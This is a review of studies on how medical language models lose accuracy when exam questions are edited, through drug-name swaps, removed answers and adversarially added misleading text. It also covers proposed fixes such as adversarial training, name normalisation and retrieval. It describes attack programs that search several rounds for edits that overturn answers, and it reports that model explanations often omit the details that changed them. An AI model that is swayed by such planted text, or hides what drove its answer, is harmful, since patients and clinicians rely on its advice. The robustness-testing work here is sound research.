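| Pan and colleagues | 100 correctly answered MedQA questions per model, up to five rounds of edits | 16, including o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | Three of the six edits change the right answer |
| Griot and colleagues | 488 new questions, each in English and French | 14, plus DeepSeek-V3 in further tests | The organ and all the facts about it are invented |

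The newest models in these studies date from 2025.

### Whether the right answer stayed the same

A new option can be as good as the answer marked correct, as in some of Xian and colleagues' examples. Studies in which doctors reviewed the edited questions give some idea of how often this happens.

One of Pan and colleagues' edits resembles a distractor swap. A language model adds about four plausible wrong options to a question and is told to avoid broader or narrower versions of the right answer. Two physicians reviewed 100 of these questions and accepted 86. If each added option had the same independent chance of spoiling a question, that chance would be a little under 4%. Xian and colleagues' program was given no such instructions and often chose names close to the right answer, so each name it swapped in may well have had a higher chance of spoiling the question.

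Removing the correct answer from the options causes more problems. Many exam questions ask for the best next step in treatment, and without that step, the second best may be a reasonable choice. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 edited questions and kept only the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was right. They don't explain what was wrong with the other 32.

Cocchieri and colleagues made almost the same edit to nearly all of MedQA's test questions but don't report a check of this kind. If 68% is typical, an ideal test-taker would choose "None of the provided options" on about 68% of the edited questions. GPT-5-mini chose it on 72.4% and GPT-OSS-120B on 73.0%. They scored 94.4% and 91.8% on the original questions, so much of the apparent loss could come from the edited questions themselves. The 68% estimate is rough because it rests on 100 questions, but it can't explain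 Llama-3.3-70B's score of 41.7%.

Doctors can make this premise hold by removing faulty questions. On the 68 questions that passed the clinician's check, all six models still gave fewer right answers after the edit. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three models dropped by 18, 23 and 25, though the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which drop. DeepSeek-R1's drop of six is the smallest and the least certain. By an exact test, it is significant at the 5% level only if the model got no question right after the edit that it had got wrong before.

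Even doctors' judgements about whether added text changes the correct answer leave some room for doubt. In the main example from Ness and colleagues, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and the answer is sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies, had a history of another inherited blood disorder and came from a region where haemoglobin C, a variant of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, is common. The model changed its answer to haemoglobin C. The physicians on the team judged that the original answer still held, and the sickle-shaped cells in the boy's blood support their judgement. But a patient's family history and origins are real evidence about inherited disease, so the added text did more than appeal to stereotypes.

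### Whether the model knew the answer

A model can choose the right option without knowing the fact behind it, as shown by exam questions about a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of the organ, including its hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote exam questions from it. None of the tested models had access to the textbooks, yet they scored 63.8% on average. Two physicians each tried 100 of the questions, and both scored 27%, about what guessing would give.

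Some of the clues were in the options. When Griot and colleagues removed the question and gave DeepSeek-V3 only the four options, it still chose the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the question was included. One of its explanations was that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. Language models had written these options, so the right ones may have had a recognisable style that is less common in exams written by people.

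The answer options in real exams can also hint at the correct answer. When Cocchieri and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the options from MedQA, it chose correctly 44.1% of the time, although some of this may come from memory of leaked questions. If a model picks an option because it looks the most specific, a new name can make another option look more specific. The model's answer then changes, even though it never had the knowledge it seems to have lost.

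These clues mean that more right answers are lucky than the earlier formula for guessing suggests. That formula gave each guess a 1 in 4 chance of being right. If the chance is g instead, the share of answers that a model with accuracy a really knows is

κ = (a − g)/(1 − g),

and the lucky share of its right answers is (1 − κ)g/a. For GPT-5-mini, with 94.4% accuracy on MedQA, that share is about 2% if g is 0.25 and about 5% if g is 0.441. For a model with 70% accuracy, the same change in g raises the share from 14% to 34%. The objection is therefore much stronger against results from weaker models, including most of those that Xian and colleagues tested.

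Testers can also choose their questions more strictly. Pan and colleagues kept a question if the model answered it correctly once, and they argue that this separates failures of reasoning from missing knowledge. But the Glianorex results show that one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. A better filter would require right answers in several formats. GPT-5-mini answered 72.4% of Cocchieri and colleagues' questions correctly in all six formats, including one in which it had to write the answer without seeing any options. If a swap changed one of those answers, it would be hard to argue that the original answer was a lucky guess.

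### Whether only the name changed

Replacing "zolmitriptan" with "Zomig" also changes the length of the text, how it splits into tokens and how closely the question matches its published wording, so perhaps any edit would have changed the answer.

Models also react to edits that involve no names. Pan and colleagues told models that more than one option could be correct and left the questions otherwise unchanged. The median MedQA score fell from 86% to 80%, and the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by more than 35%.

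Cocchieri and colleagues made milder changes. Moving the correct option to position D lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 0.5 points on average, and removing the letters in front of the options lowered it by 1.3. Their tables also show a loss of almost 10 points when Roman numerals replaced the letters. But in the text they describe that format as often the most stable, so this result may be a labelling error.

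Llama-3-8B was tested in both this study and RABBITS, so the results can be roughly compared. Averaged over MedQA and MedMCQA, its accuracy fell by about 2 points when the right option was moved to D, by almost 4 when the option letters were removed, and by about 6 when brand names were used. The two studies used different prompts and selections of questions, and removing the letters forces a model to write out its choice, which can cause scoring errors. Still, removing the letters changed no medical content and lowered accuracy more than half as much as using brand names did.

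Ness and colleagues designed a control for this problem. After a successful attack, a language model rewrites the added text with the same sentence structure and number of words but without the misleading details. In the boy's case, the immigrant parents become researchers, and frequent hospital visits become rare ones. Let p₀ be the model's probability of choosing the right answer to the original question, p_a its probability after the attack and p_i its probability with the i-th harmless rewrite. The researchers compare the shifts

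d = |p_a − p₀| and d_i = |p_i − p₀|.

The p-value is the share of harmless rewrites for which d_i is at least as large as d. They calculated it for a few attacks against GPT-3.5 that their physicians had picked as interesting, using 30 rewrites for each. In the boy's case, none of the rewrites affected the model as much as the attack did, so the p-value was 0. The next lowest was 0.1, and the others ranged from 0.16 to 0.63. At 0.63, nearly two thirds of the harmless rewrites had at least as much effect as the misleading text. Someone who saw only the successful attacks would have attributed every changed answer to the misleading details.

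Nobody appears to have run an equivalent control for drug names in exam questions, but two earlier results suggest that the choice of name matters. In Xian and colleagues' tests, close names lowered accuracy more than random names in the same slot. Editing alone can't explain that difference, although some of the close names may also have been correct answers. Mo and colleagues got different answers by changing only the ending of an invented name, which avoids that problem with the answer key. Names therefore have some effect of their own, but it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss in RABBITS or in Xian and colleagues' tests is due to it.

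### Lacking a fact and failing to use it

MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, wrote an acceptable answer to 73.0% of MedQA questions when Cocchieri and colleagues showed it no options. When the right choice was "None of the provided options", it scored 4.7%. Another language model judged the written answers and may have accepted some wrong ones, but that can't account for a gap of 68 points. MedGemma-4B could answer many of these questions but almost never rejected all the options it was given.

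*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models may compare the options and choose the least wrong one, which would produce this behavior. When its tests replaced the right option with "None of the above", every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 48.5% or lower. People may have similar trouble, since *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports parallel patterns in how humans and language models answer multiple-choice questions. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same after their edit, but a student who knows medicine might also hesitate to reject every option.

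For a swapped name, three prompts would help to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge:

1. Ask for the relevant fact directly, using the new name.
2. Ask the exam question with the new name.
3. Ask the exam question again, with the fact stated in the prompt.

If a model fails the direct question but gets the exam question right once the prompt states the fact, it probably lacked the fact. If it answers the direct question correctly but still fails the exam question, it had the fact and didn't use it. A model that fails the exam question even when the prompt states the fact has some other problem, such as poor reasoning or a reaction to the changed text.

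The evidence on brand names mostly suggests that models fail to use knowledge available to them, since Bitterman reports that scores fell even when the prompt gave both names. But a question may require more than knowing that Zomig is zolmitriptan. When a wrong option is swapped, the important fact is usually about the correct answer, so a direct question testing the model's knowledge should cover that answer as well as the new name.

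Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for running these prompts. Ness and colleagues examined the step-by-step explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave after successful attacks. The explanation mentioned none of the added information in 10 to 20% of cases, and it left out at least one added detail in most cases.

### Average loss and worst case

RABBITS uses one fixed brand name per drug, so it measures how much accuracy a model would lose, on average, when people use those names. In Xian and colleagues' eight-query tests and the attacks by Ness and colleagues and Pan and colleagues, a program tries several edits and stops at the first failure. These methods measure the worst case the program can find, which shows whether a persistent tester can make the model fail.

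These measures can differ widely on the same questions. In *ReMedQA*, which presents questions in seven formats, GPT-5-mini's average accuracy was 84.4%, but it answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly in all seven. If its errors had been independent across formats, it would have answered only about 30% correctly in all seven, so the errors tend to cluster on certain questions.

The highest failure rate comes from Pan and colleagues, who report that their attacks overturned 94% of the answers that models had got right. The rate was 86.7% for commercial models and 98% for open ones, and even the most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions. The attacking program sees the model's earlier replies, can combine edits and has up to five rounds. Its six edits are:

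- replacing the right option with a statement that none of the options is correct
- reversing the question, for example by asking which drug is not the best choice
- making one number impossible, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and adding an option that says the text contains false information
- adding more wrong options
- adding irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness
- adding sentences that favour a wrong answer, for instance by claiming that colleagues prefer it

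The first three change the right answer, so a model fails if it keeps its old one. Reversing the question had the largest effect, with an average failure rate of 60%. The model must then name every option that fits the reversed question, and a partial list counts as wrong. Some of these failures may come from confusion about how many options to choose. When Cocchieri and colleagues explicitly told models to select the three incorrect options, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies tested, lost only 8.4 points on MedQA.

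Repeated attempts also increase the number of failures caused by faulty edits. Suppose 4% of edits spoil the question and the model answers every valid question correctly. One attempt per question gives a failure rate of 4%, while five independent attempts give 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The physicians accepted 96% of the reversed questions, but a search that stops at the first failure will collect many of the other 4%. Faulty edits could explain part of a 94% failure rate, but not all of it. That rate also doesn't show that only 6% of the models' original correct answers reflected real knowledge.

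A worst-case search doesn't always ruin a model's score. After five attempts to mislead them with patient details, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human test-taker, at 76.6%.

### Who would swap names in practice

Patients change drug names unintentionally when they use the brand name printed on the packet. They aren't searching for a name that fails, so the average loss is the relevant measure for them. A conversation may also give the model more help than an exam question does. In Flathers and colleagues' data, fewer than 1% of the chatbot answers that mentioned sertraline used only the name Zoloft, so the model could nearly always draw on the generic name in a follow-up. Lisdexamfetamine was the exception, with many answers calling it only Vyvanse.

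A clinician who asks a model which of three drugs suits a patient is asking a multiple-choice question, and a colleague might ask it with a different third drug. This is similar to a distractor swap, except that the drugs would all be plausible treatments, unlike N-acetylglucosamine in a question about chest pain. Sometimes none of the listed drugs will be suitable, so the "None of the other answers" test reflects a real possibility, and a model that almost never rejects all the options could cause harm.

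An attacker would need to control a name in the prompt, see the model's answers and have a reason to want a wrong answer. Someone with that much access to a patient's record could write a false allergy or diagnosis into it instead. Worst-case name swaps are probably more useful to testers looking for weak points than to criminals, although a company might try different wordings on its website to get its product recommended.

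Exam results cover only one step on the way to harm. The chance that a swap hurts a patient is roughly

P(swap occurs) × P(answer becomes wrong) × P(nobody notices) × P(the error causes injury),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A swap test estimates the second term, and usually for questions with four options and one official answer. Pan and colleagues went a step closer to real use with 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with physician-written criteria for good answers. One edit made the six best models break a criterion they had previously met in 76% of cases on average. But the attacker chose which criterion to target, and some failures would matter more to a patient than others. Some models also ranked very differently on HealthBench than on MedQA, so a good exam score is an unreliable guide even to other written tests.

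Griot and colleagues argue that models need clinical trials, as drugs do, to test, for example, whether using a particular model to recommend intravenous feeding reduces deaths among hospital patients with neck cancer. Such a trial would include the doctors who might catch an error. Griot and colleagues doubt that busy clinicians will read a model's reasoning to check it, and the incomplete explanations that Ness and colleagues found suggest that reading it wouldn't always help.

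### Controls for a test of names

To show that names matter in themselves, a test would have to compare name swaps with other edits to the same questions.

| Condition | What the tester does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | Ask the unchanged question several times | Random variation in the answers |
| New format | Shuffle the options or change their labels | A reaction to any visible change |
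| Matched edit | Change another word in the same sentence or option, keeping the length and number of tokens similar | A reaction to any change of wording |
| Equally common name | Replace acetaminophen with paracetamol, another widely used name for it | Rarity as the cause |
| Name with explanation | State in the prompt what the new name refers to | Failure to recognise the name |
| New questions | Write questions that no model has seen | Memory of the published wording |

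Doctors would need to review all the edited questions, not just those that caused failures, without knowing how the model answered. A fair comparison would also allow the same number of attempts to find the most damaging edit of each kind, including harmless rewrites. In *MedFuzz*, the attacker had up to five attempts to find damaging text, while each harmless rewrite was generated only once, which gives the attack an advantage.

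The effect of the name is then the accuracy with the matched edit minus the accuracy with the name swap. Suppose the true difference is 4 points and the model answers only one of the two versions correctly on 15% of the questions. A test would need about 730 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. RABBITS has 726, so researchers could run this comparison by adding one more edited version of each of its questions.

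## Ways to make models less sensitive to names

Developers can train a model on altered text, convert names to a standard form before the model reads them, or look up each drug and add the facts to the prompt. Further training on ordinary medical text doesn't seem to be enough, since three medical versions of Llama 3 lost more accuracy with brand names than the original models did. Prompting a model to reason before answering helps it reject some invented drugs, but in Mo and colleagues' tests, models prompted this way also rejected real drugs slightly more often.

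### Training on altered text

Adversarial training adds altered examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, tried it on two versions of BERT. A larger study, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, retrained six models. The main task in both was to find the names of chemicals and diseases in research abstracts. The researchers altered the text in three ways:

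- **Keyboard typos.** A program replaces one letter of a medical word with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "warfarin" becomes "warfsrin".
- **Swapped letters.** It exchanges two neighbouring letters, which gives "warafrin".
- **Synonyms.** It looks up the name of a chemical or disease in UMLS and inserts a related name, such as "vitamin E" for "alpha-tocopherol".

They then altered the training text in the same way, added it to the original text and retrained the models. This table shows F1 scores in the synonym test for BioBERT, the most accurate model in the 2021 study.

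| Collection | Original text | Synonyms | Synonyms, after retraining | Original text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 93.7 | 77.0 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 86.3 | 36.6 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| BC4CHEMD, chemicals | 91.9 | 67.8 | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| NCBI, diseases | 88.7 | 68.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |

The largest loss came from changing only about a tenth of the tokens in BC5CDR's disease text. Araujo and colleagues suggest that disease synonyms do more damage than drug synonyms because they look less like the original names. For example, "arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder", while "morphine" became "morphine sulfate".

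Retraining recovered most of the loss. In 6 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, the retrained model scored higher on text with synonyms than the original model had on unaltered text. Retraining usually did little harm to scores on unaltered text, but all six models lost between 0.7 and 3.4 points on BC5CDR's unaltered disease text.

Retraining hurt performance more on a second task in the 2020 study, rating how similar two sentences are. Before retraining, one BERT model's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings. After retraining, the correlation on unaltered sentences was between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the alteration used in retraining. Araujo and colleagues conclude that retraining has no significant effect on the original tasks, which fits their results on names but not this drop in the similarity task.

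Retraining worked less well for spelling errors than for synonyms. Across the 2021 tests, it reduced the average loss relative to the original score from 44.4% to 21.2% for keyboard typos, from 46.3% to 15.8% for swapped letters, and from 31.3% to 0.8% for synonyms.

The difference may mean that the models mostly learned particular synonyms. The program looks up the most closely related name, so it probably inserts the same synonym for a given disease in the training and test text, whereas a random typo rarely recurs. The results for word2vec, an older method that stores one fixed list of numbers per word, fit this explanation. On BC5CDR's chemicals, a biomedical version scored 87.3 on unaltered text. Retraining raised its score on synonyms from 71.9 to 88.3, but its score on keyboard typos only from 23.1 to 46.7. But part of that gap arises because word2vec usually has no entry for a misspelled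 word.

Neither study separates synonyms that appeared in the altered training text from those that didn't, so the results can't show whether retraining would help a model handle disease names it wasn't trained on.

### A wider test, and the danger of wrong training labels

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, tested four models related to BERT on five tasks, including answering research questions and identifying how a treatment relates to a disease. They used four attacks, including TextFooler, which changed letters or words of any kind. Misspellings lowered scores by 21 points on average, and word changes lowered them by 18.9. Adversarial training recovered 11.3 points and raised scores on unaltered text by 2.4. Training on text with both misspellings and changed words recovered about 13 points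 on average.

Training BioBERT on misspellings alone also helped it handle changed words. On the treatment task, the model had scored about 69.7% on misspelled text before this training. Afterward, it gained 13.4 points on a test that combined misspellings with changed words. If the two kinds of alteration counted equally and the training had helped only with misspellings, the combined gain would have been only about 11 points, even if the misspelling score had risen to 92.2%, the model's new score on clean text.

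The retrained models seem to have been tested on texts that the attacks had already produced, so a new attack aimed at them might find other weaknesses. Some of the altered texts also had doubtful labels. One example changes "acute STEMI", a kind of heart attack, to "severe STEMI", and the task is to judge whether that diagnosis follows from the test results in another sentence. In medicine, "acute" means sudden rather than severe, so changing the answer from "follows" to "neutral" is defensible, and training a model to keep the old answer would teach it a mistake.

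If a developer used Xian and colleagues' 2024 attack to produce exam questions for training, some of the new distractors could be as good as the answer marked correct, and the training would penalise the model for choosing them. Doctors would have to check at least a sample of the questions.

Both groups worked with BERT-era models, and no one appears to have published a similar study that trains a large language model from 2025 or 2026 on altered drug names. *ColdDDI* tests a language model with synonyms after training but doesn't describe training on them. Its procedure would suit a comparison of a model before and after such training, because it filters the synonyms by seven rules and takes them in alphabetical order, so the choice of synonyms doesn't depend on the model's answers.

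Such a comparison should keep some names and some questions out of training. If accuracy improves only with the names used in training, the model has learned more names. If it improves only on the questions used in training, the model may have memorised their answers. Adversarial training could in principle help with both same-referent and different-referent swaps, but without this comparison it would be hard to tell what the model had learned.

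### Converting names to a standard form

A simpler repair leaves the model alone and changes the text before the model reads it. Take the sentence "A patient with stomach ulcers takes Advil every day." With RxNorm, the conversion has four steps:

1. A program finds the drug name, "Advil".
2. It matches the name to RxNorm's entry for that brand.
3. It follows the link from the brand to its ingredient, ibuprofen.
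4. It replaces the name, so the model reads "A patient with stomach ulcers takes ibuprofen every day."

When the text gives a strength and dose form, the program can keep them. RxNorm has an entry for "ibuprofen 200 MG Oral Tablet [Advil]", which links to the entry for "ibuprofen 200 MG Oral Tablet".

If every lookup worked, converting brand names to generic names would completely undo the swaps in RABBITS. Zomig and Ambien would turn back into zolmitriptan and zolpidem, and the model would receive the original question. Its score would return to the original level even if it had learned nothing new about brand names. Conversion would also restore the ending "-triptan", so a model that relies on endings could use it again.

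Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. Giving both names in the prompt didn't prevent the drop in Bitterman's tests, but removing the brand name might work better.

Lookups don't always work, however. This table shows what could happen with a program that matches names word by word.

| Name in the text | Result | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advil PM | ibuprofen PM | The second ingredient, the sleep aid diphenhydramine, disappears |
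| Retin-A | tretinoin | The brand is a skin treatment for acne, but tretinoin capsules treat a form of leukaemia |
| warafrin | No match | The misspelling of warfarin reaches the model unchanged |
| dimicillin | No match | The invented drug from Mo and colleagues' tests reaches the model unchanged |

Matching the longest possible name would solve the first problem, because RxNorm lists combination products with all their ingredients. Keeping the dose form would solve the second. The last two are harder to solve together. A program that accepts near matches could correct "warafrin", which has two letters swapped. But if it accepted names that differ by up to three letters, it could also change "dimicillin" to ampicillin or penicillin. The model would then receive the name of a real antibiotic and couldn't detect that the original drug doesn't exist. A safer program would flag uncertain matches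 and ask the user what they meant.

Brand names can also be ambiguous. Flomax is a prostate medicine in the US, the market RxNorm covers, but an anti-inflammatory drug in Italy has used the same name. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a system that works in the other direction, using a language model to list the brand names for each generic drug. The prompt limits the list to medicines for nervous system illnesses so that the model won't return a similar name from another class, such as a heart drug. The list still depends on the brand information stored in the model, whereas RxNorm's links come from a maintained database.

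Converting names to a standard form helps only when the swapped names refer to the same thing. Xian and colleagues replaced metoprolol with N-acetylglucosamine in a question about chest pain. Both names were already in standard form and refer to different substances, so a synonym table would leave the new option unchanged.

### Looking up the drug

Retrieval finds text from a trusted source, such as a drug's official label or database entry, and adds it to the prompt. US drug labels give both the brand and generic names, so a search for either can lead to the same document.

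Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether looking up drug information makes a model less sensitive to names. Their model, TxAgent, is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that can call 211 tools, many of which search FDA labels. At each step, it writes down what it needs to know, picks a tool, reads the result and decides whether to search again. When asked whether a patient on Prozac could also take Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disorder, it looked up both drugs and found that Xolremdi blocks an enzyme that the body uses to clear Prozac.

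The researchers wrote 3,168 multiple-choice questions about drugs and made one version with brand names and one with generic names. Questions that didn't name a drug stayed the same. TxAgent answered 93.6% correctly with brand names and 93.7% with generic names.

Without the tools, GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the original version and 77.3% with generic names. The study's text doesn't give its brand-name score, but the variance of the three scores was 9.96 and no model without tools exceeded 73.0% with brand names, so the score must have been about 70%. Changing from generic to brand names therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 7 points.

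The test drugs help show whether the gains carry over to new names, because the FDA approved them in 2024 and Gao and colleagues kept drugs approved after 2023 out of TxAgent's training data. TxAgent therefore performed equally well with brand and generic names that were absent from that data. GPT-4o's training data probably contained little about these drugs under either name, so GPT-4o's higher score with generic names may have come partly from the endings of those names.

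Access to tools alone didn't produce this result. Two other models with 8 billion parameters, also based on Llama 3.1 and trained to use tools, received the same 211 tools and did far worse. On the brand-name and generic-name versions of the questions, the better of the two, WattTool-8B, scored 40.2% and 31.5%. On the original multiple-choice questions, it failed to give a valid answer 58.9% of the time, often because it chose the wrong tool or repeated the same search.

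The retrieved facts mattered too. When the researchers replaced the real tools with a language model that imitated them, TxAgent's accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.8% to 72.7% with GPT-4o and to 68.7% with Llama. They didn't repeat this comparison with brand and generic names, so we can't tell from it how much of the resistance to name changes came from the labels.

The test favours TxAgent because the training questions and the test questions both come largely from FDA labels, which many of its tools also search. TxAgent may do less well on questions whose answers aren't in a label.

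TxAgent was also less reliable when the text didn't name the drug. In 626 questions, the researchers replaced the name with a description of what the drug does. TxAgent chose the right answer in 90.4% of them but identified the drug in only 60.1%, and it did both in 56.5%. The abstract claims almost no variation between brand names, generic names and descriptions, but the small variance it cites covers only the versions that name the drug.

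Retrieval takes more work than a lookup table. Gao and colleagues trained TxAgent on 378,027 samples, and its training examples averaged about 3.3 tool calls per question. Each extra call could retrieve the wrong page. Retrieval also has to start from a name or a good description, so misspellings and ambiguous brand names can cause the same problems as in conversion.

Giving a model the relevant reference text doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Li and colleagues gave a model the ten most relevant pharmacopoeia entries for each question about Chinese medicines, it still accepted about a third of the false ingredient lists.

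Unlike conversion, retrieval could help with a different-referent swap. A model that doesn't recognise N-acetylglucosamine could look it up, find no use for it in treating chest pain and rule it out. But the brand and generic versions of Gao and colleagues' questions test only same-referent swaps. To test retrieval on distractors, researchers would need to give the model information about all four options, because information about only the new name would make that option stand out.

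### Choosing tests that match the use

No fix covers every name swap, so developers have to decide which failures matter most for a particular product. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write down these priorities before testing. It cites the 2024 attack on exam questions, which Xian also led, as one way to test a model's medical knowledge.

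They call the document a robustness specification. It lists the situations in which a model must keep working for a given task, and developers turn each item into a few measurable tests. One of their two examples is an imagined chatbot for over-the-counter medicines. Its list includes conversations of up to 12 turns, typos, the products of major drug companies, harmful drug combinations, missing patient information and drugs that don't exist. For some items, such as a customer asking for a prescription drug, the chatbot should refuse.

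Xian and colleagues contrast this with tests that allow any change within a mathematical limit, such as a maximum number of altered letters. Those tests are easier to define, but they include many changes that no customer would make. Tests of the pharmacy chatbot would cover brand names and likely typing errors before rare chromosome disorders. N-acetylglucosamine is an odd choice in an exam question about chest pain, but it could matter here because shops sell it as a supplement.

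Of more than 50 biomedical models examined, 31.4% had no robustness test at all, and only 5.9% had been tested on data that deliberately differed from their training data. The most common evidence of robustness, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is little evidence that a model can handle different names if all the datasets use generic ones. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a later review, adds that the data in robustness tests don't always resemble routine clinical records in structure or completeness.

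The proposal doesn't repair a model, and the researchers haven't shown that products with a specification make fewer errors. They point out that test results could help users choose a more reliable prompt, which takes few resources, or help developers choose a training method, which takes far more. The pharmacy example also sets no pass marks, so a developer would still have to decide how often the chatbot may give different advice about Advil and ibuprofen and still be fit for sale.
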